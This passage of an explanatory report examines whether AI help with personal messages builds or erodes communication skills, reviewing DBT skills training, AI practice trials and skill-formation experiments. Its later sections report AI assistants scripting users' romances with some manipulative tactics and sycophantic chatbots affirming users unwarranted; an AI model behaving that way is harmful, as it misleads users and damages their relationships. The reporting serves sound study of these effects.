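| Mindful | Sticks to the point if her mother attacks her or changes the subject | "I'd still like you to call first." |
| Appear confident | Looks at her mother and speaks steadily, without "I'm not sure" | |
| Negotiate | Offers something else, or asks her mother for a solution | "Would it be easier to text me from the bus?" |

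An assistant could write the first four lines for her. She would need to practise staying on the subject and appearing confident, because both depend on what she does when her mother answers. Sending a text message would let her avoid doing either.

Before she fills in the steps on the worksheet, she ranks three goals: getting what she wants, keeping the relationship, and keeping her self-respect. If the relationship matters most, she may use gentler wording and spend more time acknowledging her mother's feelings. If her self-respect matters most, the advice is to be truthful, stick to her values and not apologise for asking.

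Another exercise helps her decide how hard to push. She answers ten questions, such as whether her mother is able to do what she's asking and whether this is a good time to ask. For each "yes", she puts an imaginary dime in the bank. With a dollar she should ask very firmly, and with nothing she shouldn't even hint. She can also consider whether some questions matter much more than others, so she isn't supposed to decide by the total alone.

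The CFPCN workbook also lists lack of skill as only one of several reasons people fail to get what they want. They may not know what they want, or be too angry or ashamed to use the skills they have. They may care more about feeling better now than about the next ten years. They may believe they don't deserve what they are asking for, or the other person may simply have more power. Someone who is unsure what she wants from her mother needs help deciding, because a well-phrased request could commit her to the wrong thing. And practice won't make someone agree to a reasonable request if they are determined to refuse it.

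### Do the skills explain why people improve?

Neacsiu, Rizvi and Linehan (2010) examined whether DBT works because people use its skills. *How do patients with borderline personality disorder experience Distress Tolerance Skills* reports that patients in the study used the skills more during treatment, and that this increase statistically accounted for improvements in suicidal behaviour, depression and control of anger.

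That supports teaching skills, but there are three reasons for caution. Patients reported their own use of skills, as *Assertive Anger Mediates Effects of Dialectical Behaviour-informed Skills Training* (2016) points out, and people who feel better may remember using more of them. Feeling better may also make the skills easier to use, which could explain part of the link. The measure covered DBT skills in general, so it can't show what DEAR MAN contributes. The 2016 trial comes somewhat closer, because it found that assertive anger accounted for part of the benefit of skills training.

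In a later trial, Linehan's team randomly assigned 99 women with borderline personality disorder and a high risk of suicide to one of three versions of DBT for a year. One version had no skills training. *Various DBT Interventions Reduce Suicide Risk*, in Psychiatric News, reports that all three reduced suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts by similar amounts, though Linehan had been sure that the full treatment would be far better. The researchers still concluded that the versions with skills training were more effective overall, but a good relationship with a therapist evidently helps a lot too. None of these trials measured whether people became better at asking for things.

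### Practice between sessions

A therapist sees most patients for about an hour a week, and difficult conversations usually happen at other times, so DBT and cognitive behavioural therapy both include homework. *DEAR MAN Homework* (Gill, 2014) has patients write a plan for a request that could lead to conflict. On the CFPCN practice sheet, patients also write down what made it easy or difficult once they have tried it. The therapist can then comment on the patient's own account of a real conversation instead of a hypothetical one.

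In treatment for anxiety, homework usually means facing a feared situation without the therapist. Winkler, Koval and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes* that these exercises may be even more meaningful than those done in sessions, because the patient does them alone. Inhibitory learning is another reason to practise in several places, since a man who has calmly refused a request in his therapist's office may be as frightened as ever of refusing one in his father's kitchen.

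Most studies of how exposure changes people's expectations have looked only at sessions, not homework. To fill that gap, Winkler and colleagues planned a study in which 65 adults with social anxiety disorder would record on their phones what they feared before each exercise, in sessions and at home, and what actually happened. Their paper describes the plan and has no results. Bandura and colleagues' comparison of people who did and didn't practise alone is better evidence that such practice helps, though its participants had phobias and were not preparing for conversations.

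### Applying this to a difficult message

Tutors, assertiveness trainers and therapists worked on very different problems, but their methods overlap. The learner makes an attempt, somebody responds to that particular attempt, the help shrinks, and the learner finishes by doing it alone. For a man who wants to get better at writing to his estranged brother, the process might look like this:

1. He writes two rough sentences before anyone shows him an example.
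2. A friend tells him that the second sentence blames his brother, and he rewrites it.
3. For the next message, the friend asks only whether it says what he meant to say.
4. He writes and sends the one after that without showing it to anyone.

The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. The experiments on refusals support practice combined with advice about what makes a response work. Bandura's research supports finishing alone. The case for attempting first rests more on reasoning and on correlations like those from the algebra pupils. Someone who can't produce even two sentences should have an example or a simpler task. The evidence that shrinking the help gradually speeds up learning is also weak. It mainly helps by making the final step less frightening and letting the friend see early if the man isn't ready for it.

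How his brother reacts is a poor measure of progress, because his brother may answer a good message coldly or forgive a clumsy one. Comparing his first rough sentences with the ones he later writes alone would show more, and hearing what he says when his brother phones would be better still.

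## Does AI help leave people better or worse at communicating without it?

When an assistant drafts a man's apology to his wife, the message reads the same whether he learned something from it, learned nothing, or got a little more out of practice.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, measures what someone has learned with a short formula. *K*₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start, and *K*₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using AI:

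change in ability = *K*₁ − *K*₀

The quality of what people write with an AI doesn't show how well they communicate without it. Suppose readers rate a man's own apologies to his wife 4 out of 10 and his assisted ones 8. If he still scores 4 when he writes alone six months later, he hasn't learned to apologize better, even if the assisted apologies helped his marriage. If he scores 5, the assistant may have taught him something, but he may also have learned from six more months of marriage. Only a comparison with similar men who had no assistant could separate the two effects.

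Measuring *K*₁ takes a transfer test, and Fan wants it to cover retention over time and problems the person hasn't seen before.

### Can people practise with an AI and then manage alone?

Researchers have built several AI systems to train people for hard conversations. Two early ones ran on GPT-4, which is now long out of date. Shaikh and colleagues simulated conflicts in which the user had to calm an angry person (*Rehearsal*, 2023). Lin, Sharma and colleagues had people practise the DEAR MAN steps on a difficult conversation from their own lives (*IMBUE*, 2024). More recently, Louie, Shah and colleagues gave novice counsellors AI patients to talk to (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, 2025). Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had people comfort AI characters with troubles such as a lost job or a death in the family (*Practicing with language models cultivates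 human empathic communication*, 2026).

All four teams randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and then tested them without help.

| Trial | People | What the groups had | Result without help | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | 40 US adults | A video and notes, with or without simulated conflicts | Appeals to both sides' interests: 3.0 per chat with the simulation, 1.5 without | Same session |
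| Lin and colleagues | 86 online workers | Simulated conversations, with or without feedback | Skill scores rose 17.6% with feedback, 0.1% without | Same session |
| Louie and colleagues | 94 novice counsellors | AI patients, with or without feedback | Share of replies showing strong empathy: up 5 percentage points with feedback, down 10 without | Same 75-minute session |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 US adults | Practice alone, or with videos, an AI coach or both | Empathy scores beat practice alone by 0.55 standard deviations (videos), 0.98 (coach) and 1.26 (both) | Same session |

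In the largest trial, each person had three four-minute text conversations. After the first and second, people in the coaching group got about 120 words of comments on what they had written and could ask the coach questions. They then had the next conversation without help. About a third of the coach's sentences were about acknowledging the other person's feelings, and a quarter discouraged unsolicited advice. People used one of the coach's example phrases in full in only 1.3% of conversations, so they seem to have learned the approach without memorising the lines.

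The gain was large on average but varied between people. About 22% of coached people improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who only practised. Two videos totalling 90 seconds produced more than half of the coach's effect, so much of the benefit may come just from hearing that a grieving friend wants to be listened to.

An AI scored the conversations on the same six behaviours that the coach taught, so people could have learned to raise their scores without communicating better. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations. When the gap in scores was large, these people usually preferred the conversation with the higher score. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time. The result for IMBUE is less secure, because the same model gave people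 feedback and scored their skill.

### Is practice enough without feedback?

Practice without feedback may make people more confident without making them better. In the study of novice counsellors, those who practised with AI patients but got no feedback became more confident in their listening skills while showing less empathy. Louie and colleagues think this was an unintended effect of how the AI patients reacted. The patients were sceptical of suggestions, so the counsellors made fewer bad ones. But the patients reacted in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so the counsellors had no reason to stay warm. In the IMBUE trial, simulation alone raised people's confidence by 17% but left their skill unchanged.

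The woman who missed her sister's birthday dinner could run into the same problem if she rehearses the phone call with an assistant. If the assistant plays a sister who forgives her after two sentences, she may go into the real call with the same excuse and more confidence in it. Shaikh and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was given only a description of a conflict, the character it played gave in too quickly. To fix this, they had to make it plan each reply and keep track of how angry the character should be.

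The evidence for feedback is strong for empathy and weaker for other skills. The counsellors who got feedback asked better questions and reflected more of what the patient had said, but their gains on these skills weren't significantly larger than those of the group that practised alone. Their rise in empathy wasn't significant on its own, but the gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups was. The counsellors also met a different patient in each test. This could explain some of the fall in empathy among those who practised alone, but not the gap between the groups if both met the same patients.

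Only Shaikh and colleagues tested people in conversation with another person. Each participant had a final text conversation about an unfamiliar conflict with a researcher who didn't know how they had trained. People who had used the simulation relied on threats and other pressure about a third as often as those who had only seen the video and notes. They scored no better on a quiz about the theory, so reading about conflict and handling it seem to be fairly separate skills. But the simulation group also had the video and notes, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much from extra time spent practising.

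Lin and colleagues also tested transfer by asking each person for two difficult situations, training them on the easier one, and then having them try the harder one without feedback. Skill carried over, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and held only in comparison with the same people's first attempt at the easier situation. Confidence and calm didn't carry over. Someone who practises asking a friend to repay a loan may therefore get better at raising a difficult subject with their mother without feeling calmer or more confident about it.

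None of the four trials tested anyone again days or weeks later. They also can't show whether such training suits everyone. Lin and colleagues, for example, didn't consider mental health conditions that affect communication, or cultures where what they count as confidence would seem aggressive. An autistic user might want to practice quite different skills from the ones that earn a high score from a model.

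### What happens when the AI does the work?

These systems were all designed for people to do the writing themselves, but ChatGPT will usually write a breakup text for anyone who asks. The best evidence on how handing over a whole task affects people's skills comes from mathematics and programming.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classes at a school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

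| Compared with students who had no AI | Grades in practice | Grades in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch", in the researchers' word, and later did worse in the exam. The students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades, then did about as well in the exam as students who had worked alone. The tutor's hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but there is no sign that they taught anything extra. Fan adds that failing to detect a deficit doesn't prove there was none.

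In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar drawback among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. In a quiz straight afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time composing questions.

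How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

- Four people who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz.
- Seven who only asked about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%.
- Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%.
- Four who kept asking it to check or repair their code averaged 24%, and were also the slowest.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been keener to learn to begin with. Still, the last group resembles the man who writes his own texts and has every one approved. Writing the first version yourself may not teach you much if someone else always finds the faults.

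AI help can also make people less willing to persist. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After using AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Fan notes that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. If the same happened with messages, a woman might still be able to write to her father but give up after one bad sentence, which would also be a form of dependence.

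In contrast, Fan describes a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. So AI can improve people's unaided performance, and whether it does appears to depend on how much of the thinking they do themselves.

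That explanation is plausible but unproven, because researchers can randomly assign people a tool but not how they use it. Students given hints can click through them without thinking, and students given a finished answer can learn a lot by reading it carefully.

### How much of this applies to personal messages?

The closest result comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite, in which people used AI for ordinary writing tasks such as a Facebook post, a performance review or a welcoming email. The AI improved their work, but the improvement didn't last when they next did a task alone. That is milder than the result in mathematics. It suggests that people learn little from AI drafting, but not that it makes them worse at writing.

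Having an assistant draft an apology probably harms a person's skills less than having it solve an equation, because the students and programmers were learning something new, whereas most adults have been apologising since childhood. Someone who has written many kind letters won't forget how because an assistant wrote a few. The results probably apply better to a teenager in a first relationship, or to anyone facing a kind of conversation they have never had.

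The students also had to take the exam, whereas people can choose not to apologise. Someone who would otherwise stay silent gets no practice either way, so using an AI draft does little to weaken their skills.

People working alone also get clearer feedback on code than on personal messages. Faulty code often produces an error message. The programmers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing them is largely why they learned more. A bad apology may get only a short reply, or none, so the sender can't tell which sentence did the damage. People therefore probably learn less from struggling alone with messages than with code. The results for the counsellors who practised without feedback suggest that people can even learn the wrong thing this way.

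These differences weaken the case against having AI draft messages, but they strengthen the case for having it comment on a person's own attempt. Such comments give letter writers feedback they usually lack, similar to what programmers get from error messages.

### What do users themselves report?

In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others. They were happy to have AI write or polish work messages. With partners, friends and family, they generally disliked that and preferred to take ideas from the AI and find their own words. One man, Jack, said he could have come up with the wording himself, but that the AI gave him a perspective he hadn't considered.

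About half said AI had helped their relationships, and these people tended to use it less over time. Jimmy used to ask it what to do next with the woman who is now his girlfriend, and says he can handle similar situations alone. Maggie noticed that the AI's answers began with empathy, then explained it, and only then made suggestions. She started doing something similar in her own conversations. The other half saw little or no effect on their relationships, and most of them wanted to keep using it, some because it calmed them down.

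Wan and Hwang suggest that people may use good AI guidance less over time, because they learn from it and stop needing it. If this were right, falling use would be a sign of success, and an assistant that people consulted about every quarrel would probably be failing them.

But people might use AI less for other reasons. Jimmy has a girlfriend now, so he has fewer puzzling signals from strangers to interpret. People whose relationships are going well, for any reason, have fewer quarrels to ask about. Some participants had cut down deliberately because they were afraid of relying on AI too much, which shows self-control but is little evidence of skill. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they had to rely on participants' memories of how their use had changed.

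The sample adds to the problem. The researchers recruited through social media posts and personal contacts, and accepted only people who had used AI for advice. This would have excluded anyone who has AI write whole messages but never asks it for advice. People who tried it once and gave up after a disastrous conversation also had little reason to volunteer.

People also judge their own communication skills poorly. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person, while the AI scorer rated 9% as having done so effectively. Self-ratings explained less than 3% of the variation in measured performance, so people who rated themselves highly weren't noticeably better than those who didn't. Mathematics students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the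 business school's online journal.

People can also underestimate how well they communicate. In the *Rehearsal* trial, people who had trained with the simulation used less pressure in a live conflict than the other group did, but afterward described themselves as more forceful. Coco, whom Wan and Hwang interviewed, wondered whether she would still communicate well if she stopped using AI. She may do better than she fears. An interview can't settle that, but she would learn more by writing for ten minutes without the assistant.

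### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to drafting or coaching for their own personal messages and then tested them alone. A trial that did so could work like this:

1. Recruit adults who have difficult messages to write over the next six weeks, including some who are very anxious about it and some who write in a second language.
2. Test everyone without AI. Each person writes an apology and a refusal for invented situations, then makes a short phone call to an actor who doesn't accept the first thing they say.
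3. Randomly assign them to one of three groups. One gets an assistant that writes finished messages, one gets an assistant that comments on their attempts, and one gets no assistant.
4. Repeat the tests with new situations after six weeks, and again three months later.
5. Have people who don't know the groups or the dates compare each participant's early and late messages.

The coaching assistant should give specific instructions as well as ask questions. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds that students revised a piece of work were about three times as high after specific instructions as after prompts to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best. An assistant that answered every request with "What do you want to say?" would be an unfairly weak version of coaching.

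Keeping people away from AI would be harder. In the first pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about a quarter still did. That was in a single session. Over six weeks, many people in the group without an assistant would surely open ChatGPT, and so would some who found the coaching tiresome. The researchers would have to supervise the tests by video and record people's screens. They should also compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, including people who gave up on their assistant, because counting only those who stuck with the coaching would make it look better than it is.

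The trial would need to be larger than most of those above. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. For a modest difference of 0.3, that is 16 / 0.09, or about 180 people per group. Three groups would need about 530 people, and about 700 if a quarter of them dropped out before the last test.

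The researchers should measure more than skill, because a writing test would miss the dependence of someone who writes well but still can't send a message without approval. They should also count how many difficult messages participants planned to send and how many of those they sent. At the last test, they could let participants choose whether to send a real message as written or have an assistant rewrite it first.

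If the drafting group wrote worse alone than the group with no assistant, the worry about lost skill would be justified. If those two groups wrote equally well and the coaching group wrote better, people who had messages drafted for them would miss only a chance to learn, which many might reasonably accept on a bad evening. If the drafting group lost no skill or confidence and sent far more of the messages that the others kept putting off, an assistant that insisted on coaching would serve some users badly.

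## What happens when people keep returning to an assistant about a relationship?

The trials of AI training for hard conversations each took place within a single day, but people may ask an assistant about the same relationship week after week. Some researchers have studied repeated use by analysing records of real conversations, which show what people do with an assistant but not what they would have done without it. Others have run experiments lasting days or weeks. These can show cause and effect, but they have mostly measured feelings and expectations, not how well people communicate.

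### Handing over a romance one message at a time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's life in one of three ways:

- Reality distortion, in which the user comes to believe something false, for example that a colleague is secretly in love with them.
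- Value judgement distortion, in which the user adopts a moral verdict that isn't really theirs, for example that their mother deserves to be cut off.
- Action distortion, in which the user does something that doesn't fit their own values, for example sending a cold breakup text when they care about being kind.

Action distortion is the closest of these to the problem with drafting, but it concerns a person's values rather than their skills. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can lose some skills harmlessly, as sailors did when they stopped navigating by the stars. They also told their rating software not to consider whether a user ought to be learning to do the task, so their figures provide little evidence about competence.

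A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly counted the potential for distortion. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who could harm the patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does. They counted distortion as actual only when the conversation showed a sign of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent.

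One version of Claude discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, which left about 110,000. A more capable version rated the rest. The instructions for rating the potential for action distortion included these examples:

| Rating | What the user does |
|---|---|
| None | Asks for help thinking through a difficult conversation with a partner, then chooses an approach |
| Mild | Asks which of three versions of a text to a friend sounds best, then combines two of them |
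| Moderate | Asks over a dozen messages whether to text someone, what to say and how long to wait before replying |
| Severe | Over 60 or more messages, has the AI write a dating profile and messages to romantic interests, and predict how women will react |

A single request could also count as moderate if the AI wrote an important personal message with little input from the user, such as an apology drafted from one line of instructions.

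About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of three kinds of distortion, the highest rate for any subject. The rate was about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. The 8% covers all three kinds, so it isn't the share of people who had Claude write their messages. For action distortion alone, personal relationships were the most common subject, and the most common form was complete scripting, in which Claude supplied words the user could send unchanged.

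To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries. Claude described each conversation, a program grouped similar descriptions, and an AI model summarised each group. In one group, Claude scripted users' romances over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It wrote their messages to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and told them when to send each one, for instance after waiting three or four hours. It also estimated the chances of success and suggested when to make physical advances, and some of its tactics were manipulative. Users asked what to say before nearly every message and sent Claude's answer with few or no changes.

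Another summary covers about 50 conversations in which people regretted messages they had sent to a romantic interest, a relative or an ex. The AI model that wrote the summary gave examples of what they said, such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these may not be anyone's exact words. Some of the messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel. Claude had drafted some of the messages and only coached the sender on others, so coaching didn't always prevent regret.

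Regret is also an ambiguous sign. If a woman turns down a man's declaration of love, he may say that the message wasn't really him, even though he would have been proud of it if she had said yes.

### How common is actual harm?

Sharma and colleagues found actual action distortion in roughly 270 conversations, or 0.018% of their sample (about one in 5,500). The sample covered all subjects, not only relationships.

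The true rate could well be higher. The software could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. A man who sends a scripted message, loses his girlfriend and tells only his brother would not be counted. Others may never connect the outcome with the message, or may take years to notice that they have been acting against their own values. In a test, the first round of sorting also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

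Some errors could instead make the figures too high. The researchers checked the software for detecting actual distortion against only a handful of known cases. They tested the ratings of potential distortion more thoroughly, against a person's ratings of 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but action distortion was among the harder things to rate, so the 8% is a rough estimate.

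The records also can't show that Claude caused the trouble. People may ask for a script because a relationship is already failing. People who write their own messages regret some of them too, and the study had no group of them for comparison. It treated each conversation separately, so it couldn't distinguish someone's first request from their fiftieth. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, users confiding more, or a change in who leaves ratings.

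In one group of conversations particularly relevant to the anxious man who has every text checked, users asked the same question repeatedly, in up to 200 exchanges, with additions such as "are you sure?" Claude frequently told them that they were seeking reassurance, and they often agreed and then asked again. These conversations probably don't show how often pointing out the pattern helps, because people who stopped asking once Claude mentioned it would have had shorter conversations, which are unlikely to be in this group.

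### Why do people approve of these conversations?

Claude's users can give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion.

Approval was well below average when the conversation contained signs of actual action distortion, as expected, since regret was one of those signs. But approval was above average when users had actually adopted a false belief. People seem to notice when a message backfires, but they can be satisfied with a conversation that leaves them with a mistaken idea about their partner.

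Timing may explain part of this. A woman who gets a fluent draft of an apology at midnight can rate it at once, hours before her sister reads it and perhaps a year before she has to apologise without help. She may still be right to approve of it, because the draft may be what she needed that night. The ratings don't show what users would have thought of a different answer, but they do suggest that this kind of help doesn't put people off when they receive it.

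This matters because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. They often build a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and gives high scores to those people would probably like. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. If people like being told what to text, this training could teach the assistant to tell them more often.

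Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models encouraged assistants to take over users' judgement. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to draw out this behaviour, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. Another copy of Claude identified the answers that did take over. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets.

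An invented example shows what the results could have looked like. Suppose half of all possible answers take over the decision, and the preference model picks the best of four:

- If it always avoids such answers, it will pick one only when all four take over. The chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.
- If it always favours them, it will pick one unless none of the four takes over. The chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.
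- If it is indifferent, the chance stays at 50%.

Using the real preference model to pick from more answers neither raised nor lowered the rate by much. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, probably because Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But a preference model with so little effect won't lower the rate for an assistant that already takes over too often.

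The test was limited because the requests were artificial and the copy of Claude that judged the answers was inconsistent, sometimes changing its verdict because of an added phrase like "but you know best". Companies also train assistants on written principles, not just on preferences. Even so, immediate ratings are a poor guide to whether help with a relationship was good for someone. Asking the woman a month later whether she was glad she sent the apology would be more informative, though it wouldn't show whether she could write the next one herself.

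### Three weeks of being agreed with

An assistant is sycophantic when it affirms what a user believes or wants, whether or not that is warranted. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 people in the United States, on how this affects users' other relationships. The researchers mostly compared a chatbot instructed to agree with users to a neutral one that offered several points of view. Both ran on an old version of GPT-4o, from November 2024.

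In the first study, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, people who discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt they had received more of both than people who talked to the neutral one did.

The third study asked 592 people to talk to a chatbot about a personal situation, and then to imagine discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. The fourth followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

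| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral one | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effort to be understood by someone close | Higher after one conversation | 0.18 |
| Feeling that they had talked about the problem enough | Stronger after one conversation | 0.26 |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
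| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |

The statistically significant differences are small. With a difference of 0.20, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Effects this small could still add up across the many millions of people who use chatbots, but they are too small to predict what will happen to any particular user.

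Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary the gap separately. They had also classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure in advance, so the result needs repeating.

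The results come from a comparison of two chatbots, so they don't show that chatbots in general make people less satisfied with their friends. They also don't clearly show growing dependence, because the shift in where people wanted to go for advice appeared early and persisted, and nobody tested how participants managed without the chatbot. The feeling of having talked enough could be good if it spares a friend another retelling of the same quarrel, or bad if it means the friend never hears about it.

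In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is consistent with the thumbs up in Sharma and colleagues' data, and it suggests that letting users choose an assistant's style wouldn't by itself reduce sycophancy.

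In a second experiment, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, seeking advice on subjects such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. One version of the chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, one had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and one had no information about the user.

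Over five days, people felt increasingly close to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice with all three versions. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how close they felt.

By the end, people who used the version with no information or the version with a memory were less comfortable asking other people for advice. The researchers saw no such fall among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire. They suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts feels more like a machine and so competes less with friends, but they didn't test this. People's general confidence in their own abilities didn't differ between the three versions. The experiment can't show how much of any change was due to using a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

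People who return most often may also differ from other users to begin with. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed the donated histories of 766 people who also answered a questionnaire about depression. Among those with at least moderate symptoms, 4.4% of conversations concerned problems with other people, compared with 2.2% among the rest. The first group was also more likely to return to such problems month after month, and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

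Depression and relationship trouble can each cause the other, and either could lead people to keep returning to ChatGPT even if it had done them no harm. A company that found more distress among its most frequent users therefore couldn't conclude from this alone that its assistant had caused it. The late hours suggest that some people ask ChatGPT when their friends are asleep, but the histories don't show whether it was replacing those friends or filling in for them until morning.

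### Does agreement make people less willing to apologise?

Suppose the woman who missed her sister's birthday dinner asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong. If it replies that she had an exhausting week and her sister is overreacting, she may never ask for help with an apology.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had supposedly done. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and it either supported or criticised their behaviour.

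| Type of conflict | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, first experiment | 62% higher with the sycophantic reply | 28% lower |
| Imagined, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repair meant things like apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones. Making the AI's tone warmer or more machine-like didn't change the effect on judgements or willingness to repair, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human.

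The effects were smallest for real conflicts, probably because people already had their own opinion of what had happened. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and for ambiguous ones so that people's opinions had room to change. We therefore don't know whether an assistant's agreement would have more or less effect on someone deciding whether to forgive an affair.

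The "dependence" in the title refers to people's trust in the AI and their intention to use it again. That intention was 13% higher after sycophantic replies. The experiments didn't test whether people could manage without the AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study that seems to contradict these findings. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at considering the other person's perspective.

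The two teams compared sycophantic AI with different alternatives. The non-sycophantic AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiments disapproved of what the user had done, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot took no side. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, willingness to repair the relationship differed by 0.49 points on a 7-point scale between the two groups. Without a neutral group, the experiment can't show whether agreement lowered willingness, criticism raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot may leave users feeling nearly as justified as a sycophantic one does, which could also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference.

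The teams also measured different outcomes. The woman might blame her sister no more than before and still conclude that she herself has nothing to apologise for. Both results could be true if the assistant does little to turn people against each other but misses a chance to prompt an apology.

Neither team observed whether anyone apologised to the person they had quarrelled with. A more recent experiment measured a real decision, though not one about a relationship. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

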